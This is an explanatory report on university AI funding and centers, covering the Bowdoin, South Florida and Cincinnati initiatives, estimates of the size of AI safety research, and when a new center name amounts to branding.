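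The president of Bowdoin, a small liberal arts college in Maine, called its $50 million gift from Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings an endowment when she announced it (Bowdoin College, 2025). A 4.5 percent annual payout would be $2.25 million, or $225,000 for each of the ten faculty posts the college plans to create. That should be enough to pay the professors indefinitely, with a little left for other activities.

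After one year, Bowdoin had filled three of the ten posts, in philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience, according to the college's *From Vision to Impact* (2026). It expected to begin hiring for the other seven in fall 2026. It had also given professors more than 30 research grants of up to $5,000 each. Students who want to use the college's AI tools must take an eight-chapter course on the ethics of generative AI, and other colleges have asked to use the course.

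The initiative has little connection to technical safety research, though one of its visiting speakers was Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment. Bowdoin College's *Announcing the Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity* (2025) lists its aims as hiring faculty, supporting those who want to use or question AI in their work, and leading discussions of how AI will change society. Because Bowdoin has no doctoral students in computer science, these aims suit it much better than a large alignment laboratory would.

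Even a large gift may not establish permanent chairs. The Bellinis gave South Florida $40 million in March 2025, and 14 new professors had joined the college by the time it opened that August. But the college's first endowed professorship came from a separate gift in June 2026, according to Vreeland (2026), *USF Announces $1.5 Million Gift from ReliaQuest*. The $1.5 million from ReliaQuest, a cybersecurity company, also pays for a student training program. Even if the university endowed all of it, the payout would be only $67,500 a year, which would supplement a professor's salary but not cover it.

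### Cincinnati's center for trustworthy AI

Smaller centers can be harder to classify than the large gifts because their names often use words that safety researchers also use. In the name of the University of Cincinnati's Center for Explainable, Ethical, and Trustworthy AI, "explainable" could refer to interpretability and "trustworthy" could mean that engineers have shown a system to be reliable, but at Cincinnati humanities scholars study both subjects.

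The University of Cincinnati's center opened in the philosophy department in fall 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities awarded it $498,430, and the university's College of Arts and Sciences added about $165,000, according to the university's *UC to launch center focused on ethical AI* (2025). Its director, Andre Curtis-Trudel, is an assistant professor of philosophy. The five team members come from philosophy, English and a joint post in philosophy and physics. They are part of a hiring initiative by the college's dean, so the center did not create their jobs.

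The money would not have gone far toward creating them. Grants from this NEH program last up to three years. If Cincinnati's does, the center has

($498,430 + $165,000) / 3 ≈ $221,000 a year,

or about $44,000 for each team member, before any overhead. That can pay for events, some research time and perhaps an assistant.

Under the plan, the researchers will carry out three projects on the themes in the center's name, hold a regular speaker series and an annual conference, and publish articles and books. The center also planned lessons on AI ethics for schools, public conversations about AI's place in society, and a summer camp for high school students beginning in 2026. These activities match what the funder asked for. NEH's *Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence* lists lectures, workshops, curriculum development and publications among the expected results, but no technical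 research.

The University of Cincinnati's *Humanities focused AI center launches at UC* describes the center as concerned with ethics "rather than the technology itself". Curtis-Trudel listed misinformation, cybercrime, mental health crises and environmental damage among his concerns in WVXU's *Humanities-focused AI center launches at the University of Cincinnati*. Misinformation and cybercrime are forms of misuse, so the center's subject overlaps with AI safety, and the difference is mainly in the work its people do.

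Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients a doctor should see first, and the system explains each decision. A technical researcher can check whether the explanation is true. If the system's explanation for moving a patient up the list is low blood pressure, the researcher can change only that reading and see whether the patient moves back down. A philosopher can ask what explanation the hospital owes a patient who has to wait, and who should be responsible for a mistake. An educator might design a lesson that teaches future nurses to question the list when it looks wrong.

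All three kinds of work are worthwhile. Even an accurate explanation is of little use if nobody has the right to see it, and people who understand what AI does badly are less likely to rely on it blindly. Teaching also costs little per student, since thousands can use the same lesson plan. But neither the philosopher nor the teacher in this example reduces the system's mistakes. Someone who found the center on a list of "AI safety centers" might wrongly assume that its staff tested models.

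Both philosophers and engineers can do safety research. At Austin, philosophers in AHOI study alignment alongside computer scientists who test language models. Cincinnati's scholars could do similar work if they found technical partners and the money to pay them.

The University of Cincinnati called its center "first-of-its-kind". A year earlier, in August 2024, NEH had awarded grants for five humanities research centers on AI, including $499,717 for one at the University of California, Davis. Cincinnati's may be the first with its particular mix of subjects and school programs, but it is one of several similar centers that the same federal program helped start.

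It is unclear whether NEH is still paying the grant. The agency terminated more than a thousand earlier grants in April 2025, four months before Cincinnati announced its award. Neither NEH nor the university appears to have said since the announcement whether payments have continued. A full three-year term would last until about 2028, so without news of a termination, the grant is most likely still running. If it ended early, the team members would probably keep their university jobs, and the conference and summer camp would be cut first.

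### Counts of researchers, papers and posts

The available counts give only a rough idea of how large university safety research is as a whole. The most useful recent estimate of the number of people is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published on LessWrong in September 2025. He listed organizations that work on AI safety, estimated the staff of each and added them up. He got about 1,100 full-time workers, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. His estimate for 2022 was about 400, with 300 in technical research. The number of technical researchers therefore doubled in three years, growing about 26 percent a year.

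This method works well for a nonprofit whose whole staff works on safety but badly for universities, where a professor may spend only one day a week on alignment, so the estimate gives no dependable figure for the universities' share. The total also depends heavily on the counting rule. If each of the 80 scientists in Binghamton's network gave a tenth of their time to safety, the network would add 80 people to a count of names, eight to a count of full-time work, and none to a count of people who work only on safety.

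The best-known figure for papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. The observatory used software to sort a very large collection of papers by subject, and reported in 2024 that about 2 percent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so the figure covers almost none of the recent boom. The observatory also defined safety broadly enough to include much ordinary work on reliability.

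Automatic sorting has a further problem when the subject is rare. Suppose 2 percent of papers really are about safety. The software recognizes 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of all the others. The share it reports will be

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2.6 percent.

The total is close to correct, but about 38 percent of the papers on the list are not about safety. Using such a list to rank universities could be badly misleading, because a large engineering school would have many papers wrongly counted as safety research. Checking a few hundred of the flagged papers by hand would reveal the problem.

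Universities publish their own counts, but these usually cover AI in general. The University of Maryland (2026) reported more than 200 AI scholars, more than 1,300 AI papers in five years and more than 15 centers related to AI, but did not say how many of these concerned safety. If the observatory's 2 percent share held at Maryland, its faculty would have written about 26 safety papers in those five years, or about five a year.

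In the same announcement, Maryland named the first five core professors of its new AI institute. They work on logic and law, medical imaging, computer vision, public health, and the political power of technology companies. The work of Ilaria Canavotto, the logician, may be the closest to alignment research, since she uses formal models to understand how AI systems make decisions. She had been a postdoc at Maryland since 2021 before becoming an assistant professor there in fall 2025, while the other four came from outside the university.

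Nobody appears to have published a count of faculty posts in AI safety, either advertised or filled. The large gifts offer a partial substitute. Four of the nine came with a number of professors attached, and together they make

50 + 20 + 14 + 10 = 94

at Wisconsin, Chicago, South Florida and Bowdoin. None of the four universities said that it had reserved a post for AI safety, although South Florida's 14 recruits include people who work on trustworthy AI, according to Observer. If safety received the same 2 percent share of these posts as of the older papers, it would get about two professors. The total also overstates the growth in AI faculty, since Chicago may use part of its money to keep people it already has.

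A proper count of new AI safety professorships would not be difficult. Someone could collect a year's advertisements for professors of computer science, philosophy, law and public policy, and note which list AI safety or alignment as a field. A year later, they could check who was hired and what those people had worked on before. The count would miss safety researchers hired into general posts, as could happen at Wisconsin, but it would at least separate new posts from existing professors' moves and new titles.

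### When a new name is only branding

A new center or institute is branding if it gives existing staff a new name but brings no new posts, budget or research. Branding in this sense doesn't have to be dishonest. The professors may be excellent and their research important, but they would have done the same work without the name.

By this definition, neither Southern California's renamed school nor Wisconsin's college is branding. Wisconsin moved its existing programs in computer science, statistics and library science into the new college, but the college also has 50 new posts. Cincinnati's center isn't branding either, because it has a new budget and planned new projects, though the budget is too small for the work its name suggests. Of the earlier cases, Toronto comes closest to branding because it gave titles to professors it already employed, but the institute also changed its research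 priorities.

Universities are strongly tempted to go further. A university with more than 200 AI scholars could quickly form another center from any ten of them, who would still belong to their old centers. Anyone adding up the members of every center would then count many people two or three times.

There are good reasons to start with a name, however. Students find it hard to discover that a linguist, a philosopher and a computer scientist on the same campus are all interested in alignment. AHOI listed 13 such people at Austin on one web page and organized talks for them, which makes it much easier for a student to find a supervisor. A shared name can also lead colleagues who have never met to apply for a grant together.

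The large gifts are some evidence that a name can help bring in money later. Southern California set up its computing school in 2024 and received the Stevenses' $200 million in 2026. The school's director, Gaurav Sukhatme, said the gift built on the momentum of the launch. Wisconsin grouped its computing departments into a single school in 2019, and in 2026 that school became a college with $100 million from donors. Neither case proves that the name brought in the money, since both universities also had strong departments and rich alumni. Cases where a name brought in no money are also much harder to find than cases where money followed.

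In both cases, the donors gave money for AI in general, as the names indicated. A safety group that chooses a broad name such as "responsible AI" may appeal to more donors, but it could have trouble objecting if a dean spends the gift on medical imaging. A narrower name would probably bring in less money, but it would give the group a better claim to spend that money on safety.
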